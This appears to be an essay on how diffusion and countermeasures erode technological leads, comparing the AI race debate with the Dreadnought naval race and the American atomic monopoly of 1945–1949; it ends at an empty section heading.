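# Diffusion and countermeasures as limits on strategies of technological dominance

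## What a technological lead is and how it can be lost

A technological lead is how far one side is ahead of its nearest rival in a technology, measured in time or capability. States have long sought such leads, because a better weapon can make up for a smaller army and a more productive economy can pay for a larger one. Britain led in battleships in 1906, and the United States led in atomic weapons in 1945. Since 2022 the United States has tried to keep a lead in artificial intelligence (AI), chiefly over China. A government follows a dominance strategy when it tries to gain and keep a large lead as its main route to security or power.

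A technological lead can be measured in time or in capability, and a large lead in one can be a small lead in the other. A six-month lead gives little advantage in a technology that barely changes from year to year. In a field where products get much stronger every six months, it can mean that one side has tools the other lacks entirely.

A technological lead can shrink through diffusion, the spread of a technology or the knowledge behind it to other states, firms and users. Rivals may copy the technology by reading the leader's papers, hiring its engineers, taking its products apart or stealing its designs, or their own engineers may develop it independently. A rival can also use a countermeasure, which reduces the leader's advantage without matching its technology. Examples include jamming a radio link, sabotaging a factory and withholding a raw material, and a leader would be exposed to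 such measures even if it kept its technology perfectly secret.

### The dispute over AI

The Biden and Trump administrations have both wanted a large lead in AI. Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, spoke of keeping "as large of a lead as possible" (quoted in Schneider and Mittelsteadt, *The Key To Winning The Global AI Race*, 2023). Donald Trump's administration has been blunter. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with Trump's declaration that the country must achieve and maintain "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan describes a "race to achieve global dominance" in AI, compares it to the space race, and expects whoever has the largest AI ecosystem to set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. It calls for lighter regulation, more data centres and power plants, and a push to have allies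 build on American chips and models.

That last aim is in tension with the first. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published the plan with comments from its researchers in *Noteworthy* (2025). One researcher, Vivek Chilukuri, pointed out that foreign governments already worry about depending on American cloud companies, and that talk of dominance gives them another reason to worry.

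Dominance is a matter of degree. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the extreme case a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. Whether a technology gives its holder this advantage depends on the holder's surroundings. The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not do so today.

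Participants in *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's idea, tried to estimate whether AI could give anyone a lead of that size. They started from an estimate that a team with a budget of $1 billion would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, observed that even this would give the team only a modest fraction of world output ($10 trillion), and that a 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. Another participant objected that a team could control the world without outproducing it, since gaining control of the main armies would be enough, and theft can outpace honest growth. Christiano thought AI was better suited to production than to war, in which case governments would be more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than the firm would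 be to seize everyone else's.

Christiano nonetheless agreed with Bostrom that very fast progress could produce a decisive advantage, particularly if it surprised most of the world. Without such speed, Christiano saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. The growth a project needs also depends heavily on its starting budget. A project that begins with $100 billion needs a hundredfold rise to reach $10 trillion, which is far less extraordinary.

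In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson argue that competition in military AI is a continuing accumulation of capabilities rather than a race, because it has no endpoint like the first crewed Moon landing. To win a lasting victory, a state would have to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research and monitor it indefinitely, or threaten annihilation credibly enough to force permanent submission.

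This is close to what Bostrom meant by a decisive strategic advantage, so the disagreement is less about what winning would take than about whether a lead in AI could bring it about. Arbel and Tokson add that a government should defend this outcome in public if it wants it, and otherwise stop talking about a finish line.

Arbel and Tokson's other main argument is that AI knowledge leaks. Companies publish research and release models that anyone can download. Researchers change employers, spies break into networks, and developers train their own models on the outputs of others. In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI kept its methods quiet, but the release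 showed competitors that the approach worked, so they could focus their effort on it. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1. Arbel and Tokson conclude that a leader that speeds up often speeds up its rivals too.

The transformer passed from one American company to another, so Google lost its lead without any loss to the United States. With R1, the capability did cross a border, but the four-month gap is only the time between two public releases and excludes the time OpenAI had already spent on o1. Neither case shows what would have happened if the leader had moved more slowly, since a follower also gains on a leader who stands still. The o1 episode does support the narrower claim that a successful demonstration is itself valuable information, which a company gives away the day it puts the product on sale.

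Arbel and Tokson also name two technologies in which leads have lasted for decades: stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the printing process behind the most advanced chips. Both leads depend on factories, enormous investment and tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and which is hard to write down, steal or copy. Since AI runs on chips, this is a large exception. Arbel and Tokson accept this, and think that a lead is worth having and that policymakers may be right to look for it in chip design, lithography, data centres and electricity. They doubt that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems, would change this conclusion.

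Arbel and Tokson are more tentative about the commercial side. AI products have few network effects (they gain little usefulness from having more users), and customers switch between models according to price and convenience. Some customers care more about cost or speed than about having the most capable system, which gives Chinese firms an opening. This suggests that an early market lead will not keep rivals out, though Arbel and Tokson concede strong arguments on both sides.

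### Why some innovations spread and others do not

Reasoning models spread across the Pacific within months, while stealth aircraft did not spread for decades. The difference must lie in the technologies or in the states trying to acquire them. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz offers a theory of adoption capacity, meaning the money and organisational flexibility a state needs to take up a military innovation. Horowitz defines an innovation as a whole way of applying force, including the recruiting, training and doctrine that go with a new device. In this theory, once other states have seen an innovation, how far and how fast it spreads depends mostly on financial intensity, which is the cost of buying or building the equipment, and organisational capital, which is an armed force's capacity to change how it works.

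Horowitz uses nuclear weapons as an example of an innovation that requires a great deal of money but fairly little reorganisation. Such innovations favour rich states and widen the gap between the major powers and everyone else. However, the cost of entry can fall. As information spread and more scientists gained nuclear experience, poorer states became able to develop the bomb. They could invest gradually and still gain a significant capability, because even a crude nuclear weapon is enormously destructive.

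Suicide bombing, an innovation by terrorist groups, has the opposite requirements. It costs little money, but a group must change how it recruits and sacrifice its own members. The Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, both long established and successful with older methods, never adopted it, while al-Qaeda did. Horowitz concludes from such cases that when an innovation requires major changes in doctrine and organisation, bureaucracy may hold back the richest states and let smaller, more adaptable actors gain on them.

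Carrier warfare is both expensive and organisationally difficult. Any rich navy can in principle build a large ship with a flat deck, but operating a fleet around aircraft at sea is harder, and after the Second World War the practice spread much less than the technology. Most navies gave up competing, relied on the United States for protection, or looked for ways to sink carriers. According to a review of *The Diffusion of Military Power* that summarises Horowitz's figures and cases, submarines and anti-ship missiles became a far more popular response to carriers than building carriers.

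The carrier example matters for any dominance strategy because it shows that a leader may keep its monopoly of a machine while the machine becomes less useful. Horowitz's doctoral dissertation lists the choices for a state facing a rival's innovation: adopt it, counter it, find allies, or move towards neutrality. When adoption is too hard, the other choices remain, so the barriers that protect a lead from copying also push rivals towards countermeasures.

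Organisational flexibility is the hard part of the theory to test because, unlike the cost of a warship, it is not on record. Horowitz measured it by the age of a terrorist group, reasoning that older organisations are more set in their ways. Critics writing in H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for scholars of international relations, replied that this does not fit the management research on which the theory draws, and that size would be a better measure. The choice matters because an analyst who picks the measure after seeing who adopted the innovation can make the theory fit almost anything.

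Economic history offers a more optimistic view of followers. Alexander Gerschenkron (1962), in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, argued that countries which industrialise late can develop differently from those that went first, including in speed, because others are ahead of them. The HET Website, which covers the history of economics, gives Meiji Japan and Soviet Russia as the usual examples, since both could skip stages by adopting technology that advanced countries had already worked out. In 1915, Thorstein Veblen had made a similar case about imperial Germany.

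Scholars of international relations applied Gerschenkron's thesis about late industrialisation to weapons, under the name "advantage of backwardness". On this view, the leader pays for the research, including the research that fails, and the follower copies what worked, so it develops the same weapons in less time and for less money. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, reply that modern weapons have become too complex for this to hold. Gerschenkron's own thesis was also more modest. It concerned how late industrialisation differs once it has begun, and a country may never begin to industrialise.

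Arbel and Tokson do not use the term, but their account of o1 and R1 describes an advantage of backwardness, since DeepSeek did not have to take the risk of finding out whether reasoning models would work. In 2023, Schneider and Mittelsteadt gave a reason to expect this advantage to be larger in AI than in heavy industry. They wrote that Chinese firms have struggled to turn blueprints into a working commercial jet, but that learning from an algorithm is simple. They expected migrating researchers, espionage and openly released models to narrow the American lead in algorithms, and were only somewhat more confident that the lead in chips would last.

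### Inventing a technology and using it

Adoption capacity and the advantage of backwardness are both theories about whether rivals catch up. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, asks whether being first was the important thing. His *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) concerns general-purpose technologies, which, like electricity, change many industries once they are widely used. From case studies of three industrial revolutions and statistical analysis, Ding concludes that the power a state gains from a new technology depends on how well it adopts that technology across its whole economy, whereas most accounts of technology and national power concentrate on invention.

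A general-purpose technology is not much use on its own when it first appears, because other inventions have to follow, firms have to reorganise around it, and many workers have to learn new skills. With electricity, this took more than five decades, as Ding wrote in a passage that Schneider and Mittelsteadt quote. Factories had to change their layout, and utilities needed the steam turbine before they could generate power centrally. Because the work is slow and spread over many industries, it depends more on large numbers of competent engineers than on a few brilliant inventors. A country whose schools and universities turn out such engineers can use the technology in more places. Its productivity rises across the economy for decades, and it outgrows its rivals, including the country that made the original breakthrough.

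Ding gives late nineteenth-century chemistry as one example. Germany was ahead of the United States in invention, but American institutions trained more chemical engineers, who applied European discoveries in one industry after another. The United States got more out of the science despite Germany's lead in the laboratory.

The United States also had a huge domestic market and abundant natural resources, so one can question how much of its rise this explains. A more serious limit is that Ding's mechanism works through decades of growth, and a sudden military advantage of the kind Bostrom had in mind could arrive sooner. Which theory suits AI depends partly on what kind of technology AI is. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, thought it resembled the combustion engine or electricity more than it resembled any particular weapon.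 If that is right, Ding's argument applies to AI directly, and there is no single "AI weapon" whose cost would determine how fast it spreads.

American policymakers have accepted some of this. The Action Plan says the bottleneck is now the slow adoption of AI, especially in large, established organisations, and gives health care as an example. *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), a paper from RAND, a research organisation that often advises the US government, argues this much more forcefully. It criticises national security circles for training for a sprint to artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with abilities as broad as a person's, when it sees the real contest as a marathon of diffusion. A dominance strategy therefore tries to prevent diffusion to rivals but needs diffusion to the country's own hospitals, factories and ministries. The two are hard to separate,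 because foreigners can study a technology that millions of people use at home.

### Superiority and security

CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), by former US Navy Secretary Richard Danzig, questions the assumption made so far that a lead makes its holder safer while it lasts. Danzig accepts that the American military has good reasons to seek superiority, mainly that rivals are less likely to attack a stronger opponent. But this deterrence doesn't prevent accidents, because it only affects people who are deciding whether to attack. New military technologies are complex and opaque, and they interact in untried ways, so Danzig expects them to produce accidents, sabotage, and unintended effects. "Error is as important as malevolence," Danzig told the defence news site Breaking Defense in *Why a Human in the Loop Can't Control AI* (2018), adding that the people who make these errors are often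 very clever.

Diffusion increases the risk of accidents. Danzig holds that proliferation almost always follows closely on innovation, so others will soon have whatever the leader invents, and many of them will have lower safety standards and less money to spend on safety. Escaped pathogens and computer viruses spread across borders. A state that develops new technology to protect itself therefore also indirectly adds to the number of dangerous systems whose failure could hurt it. Danzig thinks that keeping a human "in the loop" to approve each decision helps little, and less over time. Danzig proposes building in safeguards at the design stage, planning for failures, and working with opponents on shared controls, accident reporting and treaties.

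Danzig admits that nobody can reliably estimate these risks, so the argument cannot show that superiority leaves a country worse off on balance. It also depends on the claim about proliferation. If a technology stays with its inventor for decades, the danger from careless imitators mostly disappears, and the inventor has only its own accidents to fear. Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of Defense, weighs the risks differently for AI. Arbel and Tokson quote him as saying that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems whose goals do not quite match those of their users. Arbel and Tokson think a race makes such failures more likely, because developers in a hurry test less and hand more decisions to machines. They also warn that a state may strike first if it believes its rival is close to a superweapon, in which case the lead could endanger its holder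 before bringing any benefit.

One can test these claims against leads that states and companies have held by asking three questions about each. The first is how long the lead lasted, from when the holder could use the technology until a rival matched it or made it matter less. The second is what eroded the lead. Copying, independent work and countermeasures need separate answers here, because secrecy can slow copying, does little about independent work, and may encourage countermeasures. The third is what the holder gained in the meantime. This can't be judged from the lead's length alone, since four years might be enough to secure a favourable treaty or permanently change the balance of power, while forty years might achieve little if rivals found a cheap way around the technology.

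## The battleship Dreadnought and the naval race of 1906–1914

In 1900 Britain had the largest navy in the world and depended on sea trade. Imports supplied 58% of the calories its people ate, so losing control of the sea could have caused hunger. Under a policy called the two-power standard, Britain kept its navy at least as large as the next two combined. Germany began to build a large fleet in 1898, under Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz. He wanted a fleet strong enough that Britain could not destroy it without exposing itself to France and Russia. He did not expect to defeat the Royal Navy, but he thought this risk would force the British to treat Germany as an equal.

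HMS Dreadnought, which entered service in December 1906, was faster and more heavily armed than any other battleship afloat. Admiral Sir John Fisher, the Royal Navy's professional head from 1904, had pushed the design through. The ship gave Britain a lead in quality that lasted a few years, in addition to its existing lead in number of ships, which lasted until the war.

### What was new about the ship

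Earlier battleships usually carried four heavy guns and many lighter ones. This mixture became a handicap as gunnery improved and navies began to expect battles at 6,000 yards or more. At that distance gunners corrected their aim by watching where their shells splashed, and they could not tell the splashes of heavy shells from those of lighter ones. Torpedoes were also gaining range, which discouraged captains from coming close enough for the lighter guns to be useful. Dreadnought therefore carried ten 12-inch guns, eight of which could fire to either side, and otherwise only small guns for driving off torpedo boats.

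Dreadnought was also the first battleship with steam turbines, which saved about 1,100 tons compared with piston engines and gave it a top speed of 21 knots. Skold (2023), in *The Race with No Finish Line*, puts the top speed of earlier battleships at 18 or 19 knots in theory and about 14 in practice. According to Gilli and Gilli, Dreadnought had the firepower of two or three older battleships. Yet it cost only £181,000 more than its predecessor, when the annual naval budget was about £31 million. Fisher had orders to save money and kept the ship close to the size of earlier ones.

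### The cost to Britain's older fleet

Britain owned more old battleships than any other country, so it stood to lose the most if one new ship was worth two or three old ones. Suppose one navy has forty old battleships and its rival has twenty. If a new type makes all sixty useless, the larger navy loses its lead of twenty ships and the two are left equal. Real ships lose their value more gradually, but the larger navy still loses more.

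Horowitz argues, according to a review of *The Diffusion of Military Power*, that Germany was inferior at first but then gained on Britain because it had no large, outdated fleet to rebuild or abandon. Skold is more doubtful that Dreadnought erased Britain's advantage. Britain kept a brief technical edge and a lasting financial one, since its yards could build ships of the same quality more cheaply than German yards. Dreadnought also ruined Tirpitz's plans. He had to suspend his building programme and start another, with ships that he expected to cost twice as much, and he nearly resigned.

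The fleets of 1914 give Horowitz some support. By one tally, Britain had 2.2 times Germany's total warship tonnage but only 1.7 times as many dreadnoughts, by then the name for all ships of the new type. The comparison is rough because tonnage includes cruisers and small craft that Britain needed for its empire.

Fisher's decision looks less reckless if other navies were about to build such ships anyway. Britain's old fleet would then have soon lost its value whatever he did, and if he had waited, Britain would also have been behind in the new type. There is good evidence that other navies were close. The Italian naval architect Vittorio Cuniberti proposed an all-big-gun battleship in print in 1903. American designers were working on two similar ships in 1904. Japan laid down the Satsuma as an all-big-gun ship five months before Dreadnought, though a shortage of guns forced it to fit a mixed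 armament. The military scholar Robert Farley, writing in The Diplomat, concludes that Japan and the United States had the idea first but built more slowly.

Germany's part in this is harder to judge. Skold describes a surprised Tirpitz who had to reverse-engineer Fisher's design. But German designers had begun work on a new class in 1903, and Kaiser Wilhelm II approved a version with eight heavy guns of a single calibre in March 1905. Fisher's design committee reported that same month, and Britain laid down Dreadnought in October. The German designers had switched to the all-big-gun layout after learning how heavily Britain was arming the class before Dreadnought, and they expected the next one to be stronger still. The German ship was a response to British building in general, and only its later enlargement can have been a response to Dreadnought.

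Historians also disagree about Fisher's aims. Skold accepts the revisionist view that Fisher wanted to transform the navy for reasons of his own and had more than Germany in mind, but adds that Germany was still among his top priorities. Germany had passed two large naval laws before Dreadnought existed, so the ship cannot have started the rivalry. According to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War, the race came into focus only with the German naval law of 1908 and the British scare of 1909. Even then, British planners were still thinking about the defence of the whole empire.

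### Germany's first dreadnoughts

By the autumn of 1905 Tirpitz had decided to match the new British type. That October the Kaiser approved a larger design with twelve heavy guns, and in April 1906 he approved the final version. In May the Reichstag, the German parliament, voted money for the first ships. It also paid to widen the Kiel Canal, which linked the North Sea and the Baltic but was too small for the new ships. That work lasted until June 1914. Nassau, the first of a class of four, entered service in October 1909, and the other three were complete by the end of 1910.

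| | HMS Dreadnought | SMS Nassau |
|---|---|---|
| Laid down | 2 October 1905 | 22 July 1907 |
| Commissioned | 2 December 1906 | 1 October 1909 |
| Normal displacement | 18,410 tonnes | 18,873 tonnes |
| Heavy guns | ten 12-inch | twelve 11-inch |
| Heavy guns that could fire to one side | eight | eight |
| Engines | steam turbines | piston engines |
| Design speed | 21 knots | 19 knots (about 20 in service) |

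By commissioning dates, Britain's lead in design lasted two years and ten months. Nassau, however, was slightly inferior to Dreadnought. It carried two more guns but could fire only the same number to one side, and it still had piston engines. The British firm Parsons had a monopoly on turbines and wanted a royalty of one million marks for each. Tirpitz and his construction department were also reluctant to adopt turbines, and German firms could not make them in quantity until 1910. Gilli and Gilli's estimate that Germany took three to five years to copy Dreadnought allows for these differences.

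Skold contrasts the 12 months that Britain took to build Dreadnought with a normal German building time of 42 months, or 35 in a crash programme. This seems to exaggerate the difference, because the German figures probably include time before construction began. Nassau took 40 months from authorisation to commissioning, but only 26 from laying down. Dreadnought was still much faster, taking 14 months from laying down to commissioning.

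Britain could renew its lead in quality only by making its own recent ships outdated. In 1909 it laid down the first of the Orion class, with ten 13.5-inch guns mounted along the centreline so that all of them could fire to either side. Skold notes that the British had taken this arrangement from the American battleship South Carolina. Newer battleships outclassed Dreadnought within five years of its launch.

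### Why Germany could copy the ship

Germany was in a poor position to copy Dreadnought in 1906. As Gilli and Gilli recount, it had bought most of its warships from Britain until 1876, and it had only slightly more than a decade of experience building its own. Tirpitz also feared that more expensive ships would break up the political coalition behind his fleet, so the navy ignored intelligence about Dreadnought and halted research on turbines, long-range guns and fire control (the instruments for aiming at a distant moving target).

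Germany had excellent heavy industry, and at the time this was almost enough. Different industries used much the same machine tools and skills, so a country could turn civilian factories to military work. Six inches of armour from the steelmaker Krupp protected a ship about as well as eight inches of British armour. The chemical industry supplied better propellant for the guns. By 1910–11 even German companies without a foreign partner were making modern turbines, some of them better than British ones. When the German navy tested its new fire-control instrument against a British one, then considered the best available, the two performed about equally well.

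Gilli and Gilli find further evidence of parity in the Battle of Jutland in 1916, the only major battle between the two fleets. British guns scored 117 hits, or 2.45% of the shells fired, and German guns scored 83, or 2.3%. Hit rates also depend on training and visibility, so they are only a loose measure of equipment. German fire was excellent at the start and then got worse, while British fire improved, which Gilli and Gilli attribute to better British drill, tactics and experience.

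Farley offers another explanation for why Dreadnought was copied so quickly. He calls it an "architectural" innovation, a new arrangement of existing technologies, which is easier to imitate than the products of cutting-edge research. Gilli and Gilli reply in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* that several of the components were themselves new. Charles Parsons had invented the turbine in 1884, but it did not reach warships until the late 1890s, and the Royal Navy was still choosing between fire-control systems in 1913. They add that Germany imitated Dreadnought quickly even though shipbuilding was the aerospace industry of its day and Dreadnought its most complex weapon.

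The German record fits Farley's explanation fairly well, since Germany matched the gun layout before the turbines, which were the newest major component. But Tirpitz's reluctance and the Parsons royalty also delayed the turbines, and both explanations predict that an industrial power would copy Dreadnought within a few years, so this case alone is not enough to decide between them.

The spread of dreadnoughts also matched Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, in which cost and the need for reorganisation determine who adopts an innovation. The new ships were very expensive, but a navy that already operated battleships could use them without major reorganisation. On this theory, the richer naval powers would adopt them and poorer ones would buy only a few. In 1914, by the tally used above, France had ten, Russia four and Austria-Hungary three.

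### The scare of 1909 and the lead in numbers

Copying ended Britain's lead in design, but its lead in numbers depended on how many ships each side was willing to pay for. The Liberal government that took office in 1905 was at first reluctant to spend on ships because it wanted to pay off debt from the Boer War and fund old-age pensions. It cut the number of new ships planned for 1905 to 1908 from sixteen to twelve, with only two in 1908. That year the Reichstag raised Germany's building rate from three ships a year to four and shortened each ship's planned life from 25 years to 20, so that replacements would come sooner.

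Late in 1908 British intelligence reported that Tirpitz was placing contracts ahead of schedule. The Admiralty, the department that ran the navy, feared that Britain would soon have only sixteen dreadnoughts to Germany's thirteen. It asked for six new ships, while ministers who wanted to save money, led by David Lloyd George and Winston Churchill, would accept only four. The opposition and much of the public demanded eight. The prime minister, H. H. Asquith, offered four at once and four more if the intelligence was confirmed, and Britain eventually built all eight (Churchill, quoted in Skold).

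Many historians have regarded the 1909 scare as a panic that the navy invented to get more ships. *Intelligence information and the 1909 naval scare* (Seligmann 2010) shows that the Admiralty had received reports that Germany was secretly ordering ships early and stockpiling materials, so it did not invent the story. However, ordering ships early did not necessarily mean building a larger fleet. One German shipbuilder, for example, had asked for an early contract to avoid laying off workers in Danzig. Still, Tirpitz hid the early contracts from his chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, so British suspicion was understandable.

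In 1910 Britain authorised five more dreadnoughts, with an option on another four. It also unofficially replaced the two-power standard with the simpler rule that its fleet should be 60% stronger than Germany's. Skold reports that Germany was expected to have 24 dreadnoughts soon, so Britain would need 38 to meet the new standard.

Britain had more money for ships partly because it was better able to raise taxes. Lloyd George's budget of 1909 taxed the wealthy to pay for both pensions and battleships. The House of Lords rejected it, the government fought an election over it, and it passed in April 1910. In Germany, where the national debt had doubled between 1900 and 1908, the Reichstag defeated an inheritance tax meant to help pay for the fleet, and Bülow left office in July 1909. Germany also had to maintain the largest army in Europe, whereas Britain could rely mainly on its navy. Skold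 writes that even at his most hopeful, Tirpitz could expect to build only two ships for every three British ones.

Published counts agree that Britain had 29 dreadnoughts in 1914. Twenty were battleships and nine were battlecruisers, which had equally heavy guns but less armour so that they could go faster. Germany had either 17 or 22, depending on the count, which gave Britain a margin of 71% or 32%. Only the 71% margin meets the 60% rule. On either count, Britain still had a clear lead nearly eight years after Dreadnought, and long after Germany had caught up in design.

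### Germany turns back to its army

By 1912 Russia was expanding its forces, and the German government began to put the army first, a shift historians call the *Rüstungswende*, or armaments turning point. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, offered to accept British superiority at sea if Britain would stay neutral in any war that Germany had not started. Britain refused because its superiority already seemed secure and it would have gained little. Germany passed one more naval law that year, but it cut the naval budget as war with France and Russia became more likely.

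Diplomacy also contributed to Britain's success. In 1904 Britain settled its colonial disputes with France, its old naval rival, in the Entente Cordiale. Germany's naval programme had helped to push the two countries together. The French fleet later took responsibility for the Mediterranean, which allowed Britain to concentrate its own ships in the North Sea. Tirpitz's strategy had assumed that Britain would have to worry about France, and the agreement undermined that assumption, which building more British battleships could not have done.

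Britain's lead in battleships did not prevent war, as Phillip Karber observes in his foreword to Skold's book. It did help Britain to blockade Germany from 1914, and the German battle fleet never seriously threatened British control of the sea. But in the years before the war, the German Admiralty Staff, which planned operations, had prepared to attack merchant ships and had pressed Tirpitz for submarines to do it. During the war, German submarines repeatedly endangered Britain's imports.

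## The American atomic monopoly, 1945–1949

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and in August it destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with two more. No other state had such a weapon for the next four years. Britain's lead with Dreadnought in 1906 was smaller in this respect, since its rivals had older battleships. The American monopoly ended on 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. An American aircraft collected radioactive debris from the explosion a few days later, and President Harry Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September.

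### Predicting the Soviet bomb

Almost everyone in Washington had expected the monopoly to last longer. *How Long Until Armageddon?*, by the historian Michael Gordin, collects American forecasts that ranged from two years to never. The forecasts of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) appear in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005), an article in the agency's own journal.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected date of a Soviet bomb |
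|---|---|---|
| General Leslie Groves, head of the wartime bomb project | October 1945 | 1950 to 1965 |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | about 1951 |
| Senator Arthur Vandenberg | December 1945 | perhaps 1947 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | about 1951 |
| CIA | October 1946 | 1950 to 1953 |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, possibly after 1970 |
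| CIA | July 1948 and 24 August 1949 | most probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |

Groves had more secret information than anyone else on this list, but his forecasts were among the worst. In November 1945 he told the Senate that a Soviet project carried out in complete secrecy would take 15 to 20 years. He had a low opinion of Soviet engineers, and he knew that the war had ruined the Soviet economy. He also knew the closely guarded secret that an Anglo-American trust controlled 97% of the world's known uranium. Many physicists had met their Soviet colleagues before the war and thought them fully capable of building a bomb.

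Gordin thinks the physicists' forecasts were more accurate partly by luck. The industrial obstacles that Groves foresaw slowed the Soviet project more than the physics did, but he had not allowed for Stalin's ability to force a starving country to give the bomb priority. Many forecasters were also vague about whether they meant a first test or a usable stockpile, which allowed some of them to keep saying "five years" as the years passed.

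Steury observes that the CIA's forecasts became more precise and less accurate. Its analysts relied on pre-war geological surveys, which showed little uranium in the Soviet Union, and assumed that each step would take the Soviets as long as it had taken the Americans. Contrary evidence came in January 1947, when a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was making 30 tons of very pure calcium a month for the Soviet Union. The United States made three to five tons of calcium a year. Calcium this pure is useful for extracting uranium metal, and the quantity implied an output of up to 60 tons of uranium a month. The analysts decided that the Soviet Union could not have enough ore to produce that much and that its atomic project must be going badly.

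A joint intelligence committee misjudged the Soviet bomb program in a 1949 estimate held by the National Security Archive. The committee had proof that the Soviet Union was producing heavy water, which some reactors need, and calculated that such reactors alone could not supply a bomb before mid-1951. The Soviet Union was using a graphite reactor instead. Three days before Truman announced the Soviet test, CIA analysts still considered mid-1953 the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb, according to Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*.

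### What Soviet scientists knew

Soviet physicists began work on chain reactions before they received any reports from spies. Between 1939 and 1941, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton worked out the conditions for a nuclear explosion and calculated that a bomb would need about ten kilograms of uranium, according to the historian David Holloway in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). The physicist Georgy Flyorov later noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear physics and correctly inferred that there was a secret American project. He wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to urge a Soviet one, as The New York Review of Books recounts.

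By then Moscow had the Maud Report, in which British scientists had concluded that a bomb was feasible. A Soviet agent in London had passed it on in October 1941. Soviet leaders did not act on it for almost a year, because the German army was close to Moscow and Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin approved a research project in September 1942, but Holloway estimates that it still employed no more than about a thousand people in early 1945.

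Hiroshima made the Soviet bomb project the country's first priority. Stalin put Beria in charge of a special committee on 20 August 1945, and by the late 1940s the work employed hundreds of thousands of people, as Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* reports. Hiroshima also proved that a bomb would work, which the Americans had not been sure of when they spent a fortune developing theirs. Steury calls this certainty an incalculable advantage for the Soviets. OpenAI's release of o1 later helped its competitors in the same way, though the stakes were far lower.

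The US government revealed more that same month in the Smyth Report, its official account of the bomb project. Arms Control Wonk (2011) describes the report as part history and part elementary physics text, on public sale for 35 cents. The report left out the design of the bomb but identified which methods of making the fuel had worked. *Солженицын и «Отчет Смита»*, a blog post by voiks, reproduces the findings of Arnold Kramish, an American who checked how carefully Soviet readers had studied the report. Kramish concluded that they had certainly noticed a remark that American officials had hoped nobody would spot: by-products of fission had almost stopped the reactors at Hanford, where the Americans made their plutonium.

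The most useful spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, from 1944. Fuchs gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, which uses explosives to squeeze a plutonium core. He also told them that plutonium atoms sometimes split spontaneously, which Soviet scientists could not have measured themselves because they had no plutonium to test. This splitting can set off the chain reaction too early, so a simpler design in which a gun fires one piece of fuel into another would fail. Khariton told Holloway that he and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, copied the American design because they were under pressure to work quickly.

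Like Fuchs, the young American physicist Theodore Hall passed on secrets from Los Alamos. In 2019 historians identified a fourth spy in the American project, named Seborer, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in US Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019). Kurchatov could not tell most of his colleagues where his information came from, so they credited him with remarkable intuition.

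Holloway believes that espionage saved the Soviet Union "months or even years", according to a summary by the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). The military history site Weapons and Warfare estimates that Fuchs and Hall saved it one to two years. Such estimates are uncertain because a bomb design is useless without plutonium. If Soviet physicists could have worked out a design while engineers were still building the reactor, stealing the design saved little time. Information about reactors and plutonium was more valuable because it shortened the slowest part of the work.

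Even with all this help, the Soviet Union needed four years from Stalin's decree to the first test. The Americans had taken about three and a half years, and Gordin notes that no country has ever been faster.

### The shortage of uranium

Groves had tried to prolong the monopoly by denying others uranium. His trust bought it up abroad, mostly from the Belgian Congo. American bombers hit a German uranium plant north of Berlin, and at the end of the war American troops removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from an area the Soviets were about to occupy. The Americans had ore that was at least half uranium, while Soviet ore often contained only 1–2%.

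In August 1945 the Soviet leadership did not know where its uranium would come from. Khariton went to Germany to search and found 100 tons of oxide hidden in the town of Neustadt, which Kurchatov thought saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. In 1946 the Soviets discovered large deposits in the Erzgebirge mountains, in their own zone of Germany. According to official Soviet figures, more than 600,000 people were working on the bomb in some way in 1951, about half of them searching for or mining uranium.

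The trust controlled 97% of known uranium, but hardly anyone had looked for more, because before the war the metal was used mainly in yellow pigment. Once governments began searching for it, they found that it was fairly common. The policy therefore delayed the Soviet bomb but could not prevent it. It also misled American analysts, who expected it to work for longer than it did.

The Soviets also had to shut down their first plutonium reactor for a year, and they produced no highly enriched uranium, the other possible fuel, until 1951. Kurchatov had originally promised a bomb in 1947, so the 1949 test was two years late, although it seemed very early to Washington.

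### What the United States could do with its monopoly

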